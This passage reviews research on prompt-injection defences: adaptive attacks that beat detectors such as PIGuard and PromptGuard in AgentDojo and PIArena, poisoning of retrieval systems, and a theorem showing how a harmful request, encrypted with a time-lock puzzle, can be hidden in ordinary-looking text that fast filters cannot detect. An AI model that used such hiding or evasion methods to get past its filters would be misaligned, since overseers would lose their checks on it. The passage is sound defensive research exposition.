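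A company might combine p-values across documents to test whether a day's inputs contain any outliers, even if no single input stands out. Fisher's method does this by adding up the logarithms of the p-values, but it assumes that they are independent. Conformal p-values from one calibration set aren't, because an unlucky set makes them all too low or all too high. Bates and colleagues show that if a large batch is three times the size of the calibration set, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 20.5% of the time on average. For the unluckiest tenth of calibration sets, the rate is about 72% or more. They provide a correction for the average rate.

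### Tests with adaptive attackers

Published detection rates usually come from fixed collections of attacks, and an attacker who can try again succeeds much more often. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

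Four of the 12 are detectors that examine text with a separate model. A fifth, MELON, runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for repeated tool calls. These are the results on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent:

| Defence | Clean tasks completed | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
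| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

PIGuard resisted injections best, but the agent completed only about half as many clean tasks with it. It isn't clear how much of that resistance would remain at a false positive rate a company could accept. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office notes, so a detector can't flag them without also flagging real notes.

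Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated attack attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the automated attack succeeded in 69%. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks either, but the researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

The automated attacker could make up to 800 attempts per scenario and saw the detector's confidence score after each, advantages that a real attacker might lack. Against PIGuard, half of the successful searches with Gemini needed 46 or more attempts. A company can hide its scores and watch for many similar rejected inputs. These measures help less if the detector is public, because the attacker can practise on a private copy.

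Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan in advance, such as CaMeL, because the attack would have been certain to fail in most of the selected scenarios.

Studies from 2026 have found similar gaps. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, tested eight defences on 13 datasets with a small Qwen3 model. Four of the defences were detectors:

| Detector | Average score on clean tasks | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack |
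|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 72% | 99% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 22% | 79% |
| PromptGuard | 66% | 25% | 92% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 12% | 45% |
| Attention Tracker | 15% | 0% | 1% |

Attention Tracker stopped nearly every attack by blocking nearly everything. On the three retrieval datasets, the score on clean tasks was between 0% and 2%. DataSentinel flagged too many long documents, and on one set of long contexts the score on clean tasks fell from 54% to 13%.

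A detector's measured performance also depends on the benchmark. PIGuard stopped every attack on two older benchmarks that Geng and colleagues tried. But when the attack was false information about NQ questions, it succeeded 81% of the time both with PIGuard and without any defence.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap. On a small Qwen3 model, the strongest attack's success rate, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. The adaptive attacks used 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, which may explain part of the increase.

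*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an adaptive attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from the models. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary code checked each reply before the user received it, nothing leaked in 15,000 attempts. That code searches the output for specific secrets, which are much easier to define than an abnormal document.

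For retrieval systems, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues covers 13 attacks and seven defences. The attacks don't adapt to each defence, so the results probably overstate how well the defences work. TrustRAG did best on NQ, cutting the success rate of the basic PoisonedRAG attack from 62% to 5%. Across the 13 attacks, it wrongly removed between 0% and 26% of clean texts.

The researchers then added five correct passages per question to the collection, and TrustRAG's false positive rate rose to between 78% and 100%. With 30 added passages and no defence, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded only 3% of the time, and 89% of answers were correct. TrustRAG removed many of the added passages, left the attack's success rate at 3% and lowered accuracy to 73%. But the added passages all began with the question, which made them easier to retrieve and more alike than real documents would be.

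### A theoretical limit on filters

These experiments don't show whether a better filter could stop every attack, but *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can do so. For any source of varied, harmless prompts, there is a model and a way to write harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from the harmless ones.

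The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create, but nobody can solve them without a long series of steps. The paper's version starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut.

A toy example has r = 2, t = 10 and n = 33 = 3 × 11. Without the primes, you have to square ten times, keeping the remainder after dividing by 33 each time, which gives 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and finally 16. Someone who knows the primes can compute (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, find that 2¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 20, and get 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle, n has hundreds of digits, and t is large enough that the filter can't finish the squarings in its running time but the model can.

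In the construction, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution. The encrypted request and the puzzle together look like random bits, so the attacker can use them in place of random numbers to choose the words of an otherwise ordinary text, which then looks just like a harmless one. The model recovers the bits from the word choices, solves the puzzle and decrypts the request, but the filter doesn't have enough time to solve the puzzle.

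Ball and colleagues built this model for the proof. They acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived, but point out that theoretical weaknesses have become real attacks before, such as the one that took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. The theorem doesn't show that any particular commercial model would decode such a message. The adaptive attacks above needed no cryptography, so better filters could still stop many practical attacks without contradicting the theorem.

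Two related theorems also cover slower filters, including any that run in polynomial time. They need weaker cryptographic assumptions but require the model to cooperate with the attacker, through a shared secret or a public key. Another theorem covers filters that rewrite the text, and assumes a watermark (a hidden statistical mark) that survives the rewriting.

The main theorem does not rule out a filter that runs for as long as the model or has access to the model's internals. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would use an untrusted model if an equally capable filter were available. Using both can make sense in an agent, because the model that reads a hotel's comment doesn't need to be able to send email.

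The proof also requires inputs that vary enough to hide a message. A 200-character comment has some room for a puzzle, but a field that allows only "standard", "superior" or "suite" has none.
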